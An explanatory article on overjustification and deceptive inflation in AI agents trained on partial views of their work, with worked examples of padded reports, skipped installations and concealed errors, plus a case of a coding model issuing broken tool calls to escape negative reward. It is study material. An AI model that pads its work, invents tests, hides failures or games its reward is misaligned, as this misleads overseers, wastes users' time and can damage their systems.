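# Overjustification: when AI agents trade task performance for visible signs of diligence

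## What do reviewers see of an AI agent's work, and how do their judgements train it?

In AI research, overjustification is a failure in which an AI system learns to do its task somewhat worse while showing more evidence of having done it, because whoever judges the work sees only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) named this failure and defined it mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. It can arise wherever developers train a system on judgements of its output, as the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all do.

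In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes on 29 February. The agent finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the existing tests, which pass. The job is now done, but the agent goes on to write fourteen new tests, most of them for functions the change never touched. It runs the whole suite three more times and writes a two-page account of the diagnosis, the repair and the testing. The graders whose marks trained this agent read such accounts but seldom opened the code, and they gave fuller accounts higher marks. The repair is sound and the account is entirely true, but the user has waited longer, has two pages to read when two lines would do, and has fourteen extra tests that someone must maintain.

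### What a reviewer reads

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. It issues a command, receives the output and chooses the next command. Its trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes in the trajectory the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' outputs. The reviewer is the person or model whose judgement becomes a training signal or a score. The report is what the agent writes for the reviewer about its work, mainly the final summary.

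Reviewers may be unable to see parts of a trajectory. Lang and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT searches the web, the user does not see the pages the model read, yet still gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that OpenAI may use for training. Other parts are visible but too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute on software for reading agent transcripts, examines one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of that would take about 650 hours. The sub-agents produced 89% of it, but reading only the main agent's share would still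 take some 70 hours, while anyone can read the finished manuscript in an hour.

That run is an extreme case, but shorter runs are also hard to read closely when there are many. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for people who evaluate models, treats reading every transcript in a large collection as impractical. It recommends reading some in full and sampling others, and suggests that for some it can be enough to read the start and the end. The agent's summary usually comes at the end.

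This situation is called partial observability, meaning that the agent has access to more of what happened than the reviewer does. The mathematical results of Lang and colleagues concern information that never reaches the reviewer. A log that the reviewer could read but doesn't, or reads without understanding, is a slightly different case. Scott Emmons, a co-author, has said that such limits of human reasoning were part of the motivation for the paper, but that it contains no precise proofs about them. Extending the results to a reviewer who stops after the summary still seems reasonable, because the practical effect is much the same.

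### From comparisons to a policy

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output reviewers will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

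The second step usually starts with a reviewer comparing two answers to the same request. The reviewer marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain choice before training. Lambert notes that the chosen answer does not have to be good, only better than the other one. In a conversation of several turns, reviewers normally judge only the last turn.

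To get from choices to scores, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one gives each trajectory a return, written G, which is its total value by the reviewer's own standards. The probability that the reviewer prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the better option. With β = 1, two equally good trajectories each win half the time, a trajectory that is one point better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points better wins 88% of the time. The calculation can also be reversed, so if a reviewer picks A over B in 88% of comparisons, they must value A two points above B. So with enough comparisons from a reviewer who sees everything, the choices determine the returns of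 all trajectories up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the differences between them predict the recorded choices. This loses a good deal of information. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the result as many features, including helpfulness and honesty, compressed into a single number.

When the reviewer sees only part of the work, Lang and colleagues keep the formula but replace the true return with the return the reviewer expects, given what was visible. The training procedure still treats the choices as if the reviewer had seen everything. In the leap-day example, suppose a correct repair with a two-line report is worth 10 to the reviewer, the same repair with the extra tests and the two-page account is worth 9 because the additions take time, and a failed repair is worth 0. With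 β = 1, a reviewer who saw both trajectories in full would prefer the short version 73% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the reports might be 70% sure that the short one describes a working repair, and so value it at 7, but be certain that the long one does, and value it at 9. This reviewer prefers the long version 88% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score the long version two points above the short one, although its true value is one point lower.

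In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at many tasks, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The result is a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the scores but does not correct them.

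Reviewers' judgements are only one part of training. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes a test suite or a mathematical answer is correct. A coding agent may well learn to fix bugs mainly from such checks. Lambert says preference training largely shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify. An agent's report falls under preference training because a test suite can check whether a crash is gone, but not how long the explanation should be.

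Reviewers' reactions can quickly feed back into an agent's training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into reward signals and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. The training pipeline at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer was not padding reports, so this is not a case of overjustification, but it shows how readily this kind of training can produce behaviour that the reward favours and the developers never wanted.

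### AI judges and rubrics

People are slow and expensive reviewers. According to Lambert, a small contract for human preference data costs around half a million dollars, and many teams that are new to RLHF use judgements from AI models instead. The developers of the latest models have not disclosed how they balance the two. Agents create an even greater need for an alternative to human reviewers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) observes that agents now produce too many trajectories for people to grade each one. The usual replacement is an AI judge, a language model that receives a record of the work with instructions for assessing it and returns a verdict or a score.

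An AI judge can read every log without tiring, but whether it catches the faults depends on what its operators show it and what they ask. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk by taking correct runs and inserting a single fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A mid-sized judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. Those flags could not have been responses to the fault, because the reply was the same as in the correct run. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those types and raised no false alarm on 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the correct originals, compared with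 100 points when it was told to check the steps. Seeing the whole trajectory helped a great deal, but the judge still missed some faults when it was not asked to look for them.

Real trajectories are longer than those at the support desk. Wang and colleagues gave reward models and AI judges pairs of agent trajectories and counted how often they picked the better one. The best averaged just under 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy held fairly steady on short inputs but fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance. The models tested, including GPT-5, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may handle longer inputs. But the research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined was about 400 times as long as the 32,000 tokens at which accuracy began to fall sharply.

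Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion, and this total becomes the training signal. A rubric for the leap-day repair might award five points if the crash is gone, two for new tests and one for explaining the cause. The two-line version of the job, which explains the cause but adds no tests, would earn six of the eight points. Some rubrics apply the same principles to every task, while others are written afresh for each request, often by another model. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can read what the reward is for, which is hardly possible with a reward model trained on comparisons. But a judge that sees only the agent's report must score even "the crash is gone" from that report.

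### The broom, the meeting and the name

People do this too. In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons told Daniel Filan about being asked as a child to clean the house when he wanted to go out and play. He could satisfy his parents by sweeping the dirt under the couch, so that the room looked cleaner than it was. Lang and colleagues call the corresponding failure in AI deceptive inflation. The other strategy, which illustrates overjustification, was to do the cleaning but always carry the broom through the living room, even when there was a shorter path, so that his parents would see him working. His parents would then correctly believe that he was cleaning, but the detour slowed him down and interrupted their television programme.

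The child wanted approval, but an agent can learn to raise the reviewer's estimate without wanting anything, because trial and error in training favours behaviour that does so. Emmons stressed that the definitions make no claim about an agent's mental processes.

The paper gives the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the other forty-five to decide what to do next. Instead, the student spends the full hour on last week's work, in far more detail, which leaves no time to discuss next steps. This example is less clear-cut than the broom, because the advisor does learn more about the student's work and might welcome the extra detail if time were unlimited.

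Emmons explained that the "justification" in "overjustification" means correcting a reviewer who thinks the work is worse than it is, and "over" means doing so at the expense of the task. The next section gives the exact conditions.

The term comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect is a loss of inner motivation after someone offers a reward for an activity. A child who draws for pleasure and then draws for a prize may draw less once the prizes stop. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the idea in 1973, and Edward Deci did related work on motivation. Lang and colleagues describe their choice of name as a nod to this effect, citing a book by Deci, but the resemblance is limited. The psychological effect concerns a person's existing interest in a task, while the theory of the AI case assumes no prior interest that a reward could displace. The agent's training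 rewards the reviewer's impression of the work from the outset, and performance on the task falls when improving that impression takes time or effort away from it.

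## What exactly counts as overjustification?

Lang and colleagues define overjustification by comparing two policies. One policy overjustifies relative to the other if it reduces the reviewer's underestimation of the work but delivers work of lower true value. Checking this requires knowing both what each piece of work is worth to the reviewer and what the reviewer believes it is worth.

### What happened and what the reviewer believes

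In the mathematical model, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the files, the test results and anything the agent has written. The agent's actions lead from one state to the next for a fixed number of steps, and each state has a reward for how good it is by the reviewer's standards. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, G. Chance can affect both the agent's choices and their results, so one policy can produce many trajectories, and its true return, J, is the average of G over all of them. In the leap-day example, a working repair with a two-line report had a return of 10 and a failed repair had a return of 0, so an agent that always writes two-line reports and succeeds four times in five has a true return of 8.

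An observation function, O, determines what the reviewer sees of each state. Different trajectories can look identical to the reviewer. For example, a two-line report of success reads the same whether or not the repair works. Lang and colleagues treat O as a fixed part of the environment and set aside the case where an AI system's own statements replace observations. An agent's report still fits the model if its text counts as part of the state. The agent then changes the state by writing the report, and O shows the reviewer the text unaltered.

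The reviewer forms a belief, B, from the observations, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced them. The theory requires little of B beyond that its probabilities add up to one, so a reviewer may reach it by careful reasoning from experience with similar agents, or by prejudice. The apparent value of a trajectory, G_obs, is the average return under this belief. For example, the reviewer who was 70% sure of the two-line report valued it at 7. A policy's apparent return, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the trajectories the policy produces.

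### Why training maximises the apparent return

The learning algorithm reads the reviewer's choices as if they reflected true value. It solves the standard formula for the difference in value between two trajectories, but what it recovers is the difference in apparent value:

estimated G(A) − estimated G(B) = (1/β) × log[P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)] = G_obs(A) − G_obs(B).

This is how the long version of the leap-day repair scored two points above the short one. More comparisons would make that figure more precise but no closer to the true difference of −1. Repeating the calculation against one fixed trajectory gives a score to every other trajectory, up to an added constant. With unlimited data, the learned scores are therefore the apparent values, and a policy that is optimal by those scores maximises J_obs instead of J.

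Emmons explained the result to Filan by saying that training in effect ranks all trajectories by how good they look to the reviewer and picks the top one. If the best work is of a kind the reviewer cannot see, training never picks it.

J and J_obs differ because the reviewer's beliefs don't always change when the agent's policy does. Suppose an agent's repairs succeed 70% of the time and it always hands in the same two-line report. The reviewer values every report at 7 points, which is 3 too low for a success and 7 too high for a failure. These errors cancel on average, so J and J_obs are both 7. Lang and colleagues prove that J and J_obs are always equal if the reviewer knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, although they call that case unrealistic. Now suppose the agent improves until every repair works. J rises to 10, but J_obs stays at 7 if the reviewer still gives two-line reports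 a 70% chance of being right, so the agent isn't rewarded for improving.

### Two errors and four behaviours

The overestimation error of a trajectory, E+, is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E−, is the amount by which the apparent value falls short, or zero if it does not:

E+ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E− = max(0, G − G_obs).

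A single trajectory can have only one of these errors, but a policy can have both because its errors are averages over many trajectories. The table extends the leap-day example with three kinds of failed repair.

| What the agent does | G | G_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working repair, two-line report | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Working repair, extra tests, two-page report | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed repair, two-line report of success | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
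| Failed repair, two-page report of invented tests | −1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Failed repair, report that admits the failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invented two-page report reads exactly like the genuine one, so its apparent value is also 9. Its true value is −1 because the agent repairs nothing and takes up the user's time.

A change of policy can raise or lower either error, so there are four possible behaviours. Lang and colleagues call raising an error "misleading" and lowering one "informing".

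| | Raising it | Lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation (E+) | Misleads: work looks better than it is | Informs: the reviewer learns of faults |
| Underestimation (E−) | Misleads: work looks worse than it is | Informs: the reviewer learns of merits |

Training on apparent return favours raising E+ and lowering E−, and discourages the other two behaviours. For example, an agent that admits a failed repair gets 0, but would have got 7 for a false two-line report.

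Each of the favoured behaviours becomes a failure when a second condition also holds. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if its E+ is higher and its J_obs is higher;
- overjustification if its E− is lower and its J is lower.

The condition on J_obs comes from Peter Park and colleagues' definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. In the mathematics, a higher apparent return represents that purpose. The condition on J captures the performance lost by providing the information. With the plain working repair as the reference, the padded one lowers E− from 3 to 0 and J from 10 to 9, so it counts as overjustification. It is not deceptive inflation, because E+ stays at zero.

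Lang and colleagues describe two patterns of overjustification. In one, the agent uses the user's time or attention to provide information. In the other, it passes over the best action for a less effective one that the reviewer can see better. One of their examples of the second pattern has four actions, illustrated here with invented values. Action a is worth 10 but looks the same as action b, which is worth −20. Action c is worth 6 and looks the same as d, which is worth 5 and carries a small risk of turning into b. A reviewer who considers each member of a pair equally likely values a at −5 and c at 5.5, so training leads the agent to choose c. True return falls from 10 to 6 and underestimation from 15 to 0.5, which meets both conditions. The agent overjustifies without writing a long report or running a needless check, by avoiding the best action because the reviewer could mistake it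 for a terrible one.

### Why a worse policy that looks better must do one or the other

Theorem 4.5, the paper's central result, links these definitions to training. It applies when training selects a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return. Compared with a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

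The proof needs only a few lines. For every trajectory, G_obs − G = E+ − E−, because one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the gap. Taking averages over a policy's trajectories gives

J_obs = J + E+ − E−.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference policy, so the difference J_obs − J has grown. That difference equals E+ − E−, so E+ must have risen, E− must have fallen, or both. A rise in both E+ and J_obs is deceptive inflation, while a fall in both E− and J is overjustification.

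The same equation limits how much damage overjustification can do on its own. If E+ does not rise, the fall in E− must make up for the whole loss of true return for the policy to look better. The reviewer in the leap-day example underestimates the plain repair by 3 points, so an agent can lose up to 3 points of true return by displaying its good work before it stops looking better. If the reviewer judged the plain repair accurately, any such loss would make the agent look worse. This limit no longer applies once E+ can rise. The invented report loses 11 points of true value and still looks better than the plain repair.

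*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a single inequality. It calls J_obs − J the evaluation error, and shows that a truly inferior policy can look optimal only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. The inequality shows how large the effect must be, but it does not distinguish between the two failures. The padded repair raises the evaluation error from −3 to 0, and the invented report raises it to 10. The paper calls any such gain a "deceptive advantage", although the padded repair leaves the reviewer with an exactly correct estimate.

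### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires deterministic observations, meaning that each state always looks the same to the reviewer. If observations are random, the frequencies of the reviewer's choices are averages over many possible appearances, and the calculation that recovered G_obs from them no longer works. The theorem also concerns exact optima, which real training does not reach, but its proof never uses optimality. The proof needs only two policies, one of which looks better than the other but is worse, and Lang and colleagues state that more general result as a lemma.

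The published definition of deceptive inflation requires a strict rise in J_obs, so it excludes ties. Suppose the agent can write only two-line reports of success. A working repair and a failed one then both have an apparent value of 7, so training does not favor either. The theorem does not apply, because the truly best policy is also among those that look best. Switching from working repairs to failed ones would not count as deceptive inflation, even though E+ rises by 7. An earlier version of the paper counted ties as deceptive inflation, which fits the ordinary meaning of "deceptive" better in this case.

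The model of how people choose is also unrealistic, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it an optimistic simplification because it lets training recover exactly how much better one option looks than another, but the failures still appear. A different pattern of choices would not always help. They construct a case with three actions in which the best action usually looks the same as a second action and occasionally turns into the third. However the reviewer chooses between the two appearances, training leads to one of the inferior actions.

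Another assumption is that the learning algorithm scores whole trajectories. Emmons suggested to Filan that an algorithm might do better if it also worked out a reward for each state. It could learn that reviewers liked the trajectories with a display because of the good work in them, and then train the agent to do the work without the display.

The belief itself may be the least realistic part of the model, because nobody assigns probabilities to complete sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces it with beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties of a trajectory. Each feature has a strength and a value, and the return is found by multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. In the leap-day example, "the crash is gone" might have a value of 10 and "the user loses time" a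 value of −1. A reviewer who credits the two-line report with only the first feature, at a strength of 0.7, again estimates a return of 7.

This change also includes reviewers who see everything but cannot judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who can read an attempted mathematical proof in full but cannot tell whether it is correct. The argument from J_obs = J + E+ − E− still applies to such reviewers, because it requires only that each trajectory have a true value and an apparent value, regardless of how the reviewer arrived at the apparent value.

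The result also extends beyond ordinary RLHF. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh on a family of methods that includes DPO. These methods converge on a policy that maximises an implicit reward, the one that best fits the comparisons. If the comparisons come from reviewers who saw only part of the work, that implicit reward is again G_obs. Emmons told Filan he believed the trade-off did not depend on RLHF at all, though he wanted to check the mathematics. The lemma supports him, since no training method appears in it. It would also apply to a manager who tried several agents and kept the one whose reports looked best.

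### Cases that test the definition

Overjustification requires no intention, since its conditions only compare averages. When Filan asked Emmons about the parallel point for deception, Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for some strange reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It seems harsh to call that robot deceptive. Emmons said the definition matches ordinary usage best when the behaviour results from optimisation, so "deceptive" fits much better if the robot opens the door because doing so brought it approval during training.

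Overjustification does not require falsehood either. Every sentence of the padded leap-day report is true, and the reviewer's estimate becomes more accurate. The information also need not concern anything the agent achieved. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a task begins by chance in either a good or a bad position, and the reviewer cannot tell them apart. From the good position, the agent can go straight to the finish or take a detour through the bad position. The detour is possible only from the good start, so taking it proves that the agent started there. Suppose the good position is worth 10, the bad one −1 and the finish 0, and the reviewer considers both starts equally likely. The reviewer then values the direct route at 4.5, although it is worth 10, and correctly values the detour at 9. Training therefore favours the detour, even though it is worth one point less and reveals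 only that the agent had a lucky start.

Evidence does not count as overjustification if providing it does not reduce true return. Suppose the testing software automatically added a trustworthy line to the agent's report confirming that the crash was gone, and reading it took no appreciable time. The reviewer would then correctly value the plain repair at 10, so underestimation would fall from 3 to 0 with no loss of true return. The boundary depends on what J includes, since a reviewer may also value being informed for its own sake.

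Merely making bad work look good falls outside the definition too. Suppose no agent could repair the crash, and the reference policy reports this. An agent that instead submits two pages of invented tests raises E+ from 0 to 10. E− stays at zero because there was no underestimation to remove, so the policy shows only deceptive inflation.

However, the definition can classify an honest failure as overjustification. An agent that fails to repair the crash and admits it has a true return of 0, compared with 10 for an agent that repairs it and writes two lines. Its underestimation is also lower, at 0 instead of 3, because there is no good work to underestimate. Both conditions for overjustification therefore hold, although the agent has displayed nothing and its apparent return is 0 instead of 7. This case does not arise under the theorem, because training on apparent return would not select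 this policy over the working repair. It can arise when someone applies the two conditions to an arbitrary pair of policies.

Deception can also count as overjustification. The invented two-page report meets the conditions for both failures when compared with the plain working repair. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, so does an agent that skips a software installation and leaves the reviewer to assume that it happened. The word "overjustification" suggests a narrower case, like that of the child with the broom, in which E− and J fall and J_obs rises, but E+ does not rise.

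Whether the reviewer overrates or underrates an agent also does not determine whether the agent is overjustifying. The reviewer slightly underrated the agent that chose action c, worth 6, even though action a was available and worth 10. In a variant of that example, training leads the agent to the truly best action, but the reviewer overrates it.

Filan compared overjustification with costly signalling in economics, where someone gives something up to prove a quality that others cannot observe directly. Emmons thought the two ideas were similar but differed in who bears the loss. The sender of a costly signal bears it, whereas an agent that pads its work gets a higher score and leaves the person it works for with a worse result.

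### Compared with which policy?

The same policy can overjustify relative to one reference agent and not another. The padded policy overjustifies relative to the agent that always repairs the crash and writes two lines. A less capable agent that also writes two-line reports of success, but repairs the crash only 60% of the time, has a true return of 6 and an underestimation error of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Relative to this agent, the padded policy lowers the error to zero but raises the true return to 9, so it doesn't count as overjustification.

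The theorem uses the truly optimal policy as its reference. Emmons explained this choice to Filan with the example of a telephone directory. An agent could teach someone which name is on page 79 by reading the directory aloud, but it would be strange to call the agent deceptive for not doing so. The reward function leaves out facts that the person doesn't care about. Using the optimal policy as the reference rules out comparison with an imaginary teacher who informs people as fully as possible and never gets the task done.

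This choice also has awkward results. Filan pointed out that the optimal policy may itself leave people with false beliefs, in which case another policy can mislead them just as much without counting as deceptive. The optimal policy might also happen to inform people about things that are hard to explain, and a trained agent could then count as deceptive merely for explaining less.

Emmons and his co-authors considered a general template into which anyone could insert a reference policy of their choice. They decided against promoting it because changing the reference policy can completely change what the definition means. Emmons said this gave the user "too much power" and that someone could insert an unsuitable policy by accident. He still thought some reference policies other than the optimum could be sensible. The paper's definitions leave the reference policy unspecified, and the theorem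 sets it to the true optimum.

Filan asked whether the theorem would hold for an arbitrary reference, and Emmons said he thought not. The leap-day example provides a counterexample. If the agent can choose only between the plain and the padded repair, the padded policy looks best, but the plain one is better. The reference is again the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, whose overestimation error is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The padded policy lowers this error to zero, which rules out deceptive inflation, and has a higher true return than the reference, which rules out overjustification. It therefore shows neither failure, even though it is worse than the plain repair.

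The lemma's conclusion holds for any reference policy that is better than the trained one but looks worse, even if it isn't the best possible policy. Nobody knows the optimal policy for a real coding task, so a researcher who suspects an agent of padding can instead compare it with a version that does the same work and reports it briefly. If the brief version is worth more to the user but scores lower with reviewers, the padded agent must be showing at least one of the two failures. Comparing the agent with the model as it was before training may miss the problem, because an agent that has become much better at repairs can pad heavily and still be more useful than the earlier model.

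## How does a reviewer's suspicion make costly display the best-scoring policy?

The padded leap-day repair outscored the plain one because the reviewer was only 70% sure that a two-line report of success was true. At 95%, the reviewer would have valued the plain repair at 9.5 points and the padded one at 9, so the agent would have gained nothing from the extra tests. But the same reviewer would also have given 9.5 points to a failed repair with a two-line report of success, so the agent would have had no reason to do the work. Lang and colleagues built two small examples in which the effects of trust and suspicion can be calculated exactly.

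In both examples, an agent installs software through a user's terminal. The output of each command goes into a log, and the reviewer compares attempts by reading only the logs.

### What a silent log is worth

In one example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and is deciding whether to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. It can skip NumPy. If it installs NumPy, it can do so quietly, which writes to the log only if something goes wrong, or with the setting `--verbose`, which fills the log with detail. The reviewer values a working NumPy at 5 points and a failed attempt at −1. If the installation succeeds, verbose output lowers the value by a penalty, r, because the reviewer would rather not see it.

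Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that r = 1. Measured from the point where the agent has installed Python, the true returns are

- quiet installation: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2;
- verbose installation: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5;
- skipping NumPy: 0.

A reviewer who could look at the computer itself would want the quiet installation. The reviewer who has only the log can recognise a failure, because it leaves an error message, and can recognise a verbose success. But a quiet success and a skipped installation leave the same log, with a line confirming Python and nothing after it. The reviewer has to guess what the silence means. Lang and colleagues write p_D for the probability that the reviewer gives to the favourable explanation, that the agent quietly installed NumPy. This number measures the reviewer's trust, and a silent log has an apparent value of 5 × p_D. The apparent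 returns are therefore

- quiet installation: 0.5 × 5p_D + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5p_D − 0.5;
- verbose installation: 1.5;
- skipping NumPy: 5p_D.

Installing NumPy with verbose logging and skipping the installation score equally when 5p_D = 1.5, so the threshold is p_D = 0.3. Training selects verbose logging below that threshold and an agent that doesn't install NumPy above it.

| Trust in silence (p_D) | Quiet installation | Verbose installation | Skipping NumPy | Selected policy |
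|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Verbose |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Skip |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Skip |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | Skip |

Installing quietly is the best policy, but it never scores higher on average than skipping the installation, however much the reviewer trusts silent logs. A successful quiet installation produces the same log as skipping and gets the same score, while a failed one produces an error message and scores lower. The average scores are equal only if installations never fail. More trust in silent logs raises the score of an agent that did the work, but it raises the score of an agent that did nothing by at least as much.

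When trust is 0.1, the verbose agent's gain follows from the equation J_obs = J + E+ − E−. A quiet success is worth 5 points, but the reviewer values its log at 0.5. This shortfall of 4.5 occurs in half of all attempts, so the underestimation error is 2.25. Switching to verbose logging eliminates that error but lowers the true return by 0.5, so the apparent return rises by 1.75. This is a clear case of overjustification because the agent gives up true return to give the reviewer an accurate view of its work.

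The same algebra gives the threshold for any success rate p and any penalty r:

p_D = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5.

When reviewers penalize verbose logs more heavily, the agent skips installations rather than doing them quietly. With half of all attempts succeeding, the threshold drops to 0.1 when the penalty is 3, and to zero when it is 4. At zero, verbose logging is never the sole best policy, however suspicious the reviewer, and even slight trust leads the agent to skip NumPy. Greater competence raises the threshold. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a threshold of 0.7 at a penalty of r = 1, so it logs verbosely even under a reviewer who is inclined to believe it. Because more of its work succeeds, it loses more when the reviewer discounts a silent log.

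Skipping NumPy is deceptive inflation, because the reviewer credits the agent with an installation that never happened. At a trust of 0.9, the overestimation error is 4.5. Skipping also counts as overjustification, even though the agent displays nothing, because it lowers true return from 2 to 0 and underestimation from 0.25 to 0 compared with the quiet installation. Underestimation disappears because the reviewer no longer has a quiet success to underrate. If the reviewer trusted silence completely, there would be no underestimation to remove, and skipping would count only as deceptive inflation.

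### Trying and failing in order to look honest

The other example concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. The agent first installs the drivers, which is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully then adds 10 points, while a failed attempt loses 5. Unlike the quiet NumPy installation, a successful CUDA installation always leaves a message in the log. A failed one does too, unless the agent discards error messages by appending `2> /dev/null` to the command. The reviewer dislikes a concealed failure more than an open one, so concealment adds a further penalty r.

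If the agent reports nothing after the drivers, there are now two possible explanations: it innocently stopped there, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error. The reviewer's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they assign to the second explanation.

Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing on this machine, suspicion is 0.9 and r = 1. Stopping after the drivers is sensible and gives a return of 1. But a concealed failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the reviewer values the resulting log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4.

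| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, log everything | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, discard errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Training selects the open attempt. It fails nine times out of ten, and the reviewer sees the error and values the result at −4, which is still better than the −4.4 for a log that doesn't mention CUDA. The agent damages the user's system in most attempts, and it scores well because the reviewer can see the damage. Its true return is 3.5 points lower than if it had stopped, while the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to zero. Here the display is an action on the user's machine, so limiting the length of the agent's report would not prevent it.

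The threshold comes from comparing the two ways of attempting CUDA, which differ only when the installation fails. An open failure is worth −4 to the reviewer. A concealed one leaves a silent log, with an apparent value of 1 − p_H × (5 + r). The two are equal when

p_H = 5 / (5 + r),

which is about 0.83 for r = 1. Below that level of suspicion the agent discards its errors, and above it the agent fails openly. Stopping wins at neither. An agent that attempts CUDA and discards errors produces, at worst, the same log as an agent that stopped, and occasionally it produces a real success. The advantage in apparent return is p × (10 + p_H × (5 + r)), which is positive whenever success is possible at all. However small that possibility, training on these comparisons cannot recover the sensible policy.

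The same suspicion works well on a machine where CUDA has an even chance of installing. The attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in three. At one in two, the open attempt has a true return of 3.5, compared with 3 for discarding errors and 1 for stopping. A reviewer with a suspicion of 0.9 gets this best policy because it leaves a message in the log whether the install succeeds or fails, while a reviewer with a suspicion of 0.5 gets concealed errors. Suspicion does harm on the first machine because the right decision there is to leave CUDA alone, which produces no evidence of its own.

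Stronger disapproval of concealment makes this worse. If the penalty r rises from 1 to 5, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.5, so a moderately suspicious reviewer is enough to deter concealment. But the reviewer underestimates an agent that stops with no failure to hide by p_H × (5 + r). At a suspicion of 0.9, that error grows from 5.4 points to 9.

### The simulation

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by running the training procedure. The reviewer was a program whose choices followed the assumed formula for preferences, with a fixed level of trust or suspicion. The training data covered all 28 pairs of the eight possible trajectories in the CUDA example, with the exact probability that this reviewer would prefer one trajectory to the other. The reward model had one score for each state. The researchers fitted these scores to the probabilities over 113,400 updates, then computed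 the best policy under the learned scores. They ran each of four settings with r = 1 ten times, and all ten runs of each setting produced the same policy. The table shows the results of ordinary RLHF, which assumes that the reviewer saw everything.

| Task and success rate | Reviewer's belief | Learned policy | True return | Best possible | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Verbose installation | 1.5 | 2 | Overjustification |
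| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Skip | 0 | 2 | Both |
| CUDA, 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Discard errors | 3 | 3.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Open attempt | −2.5 | 1 | Overjustification |

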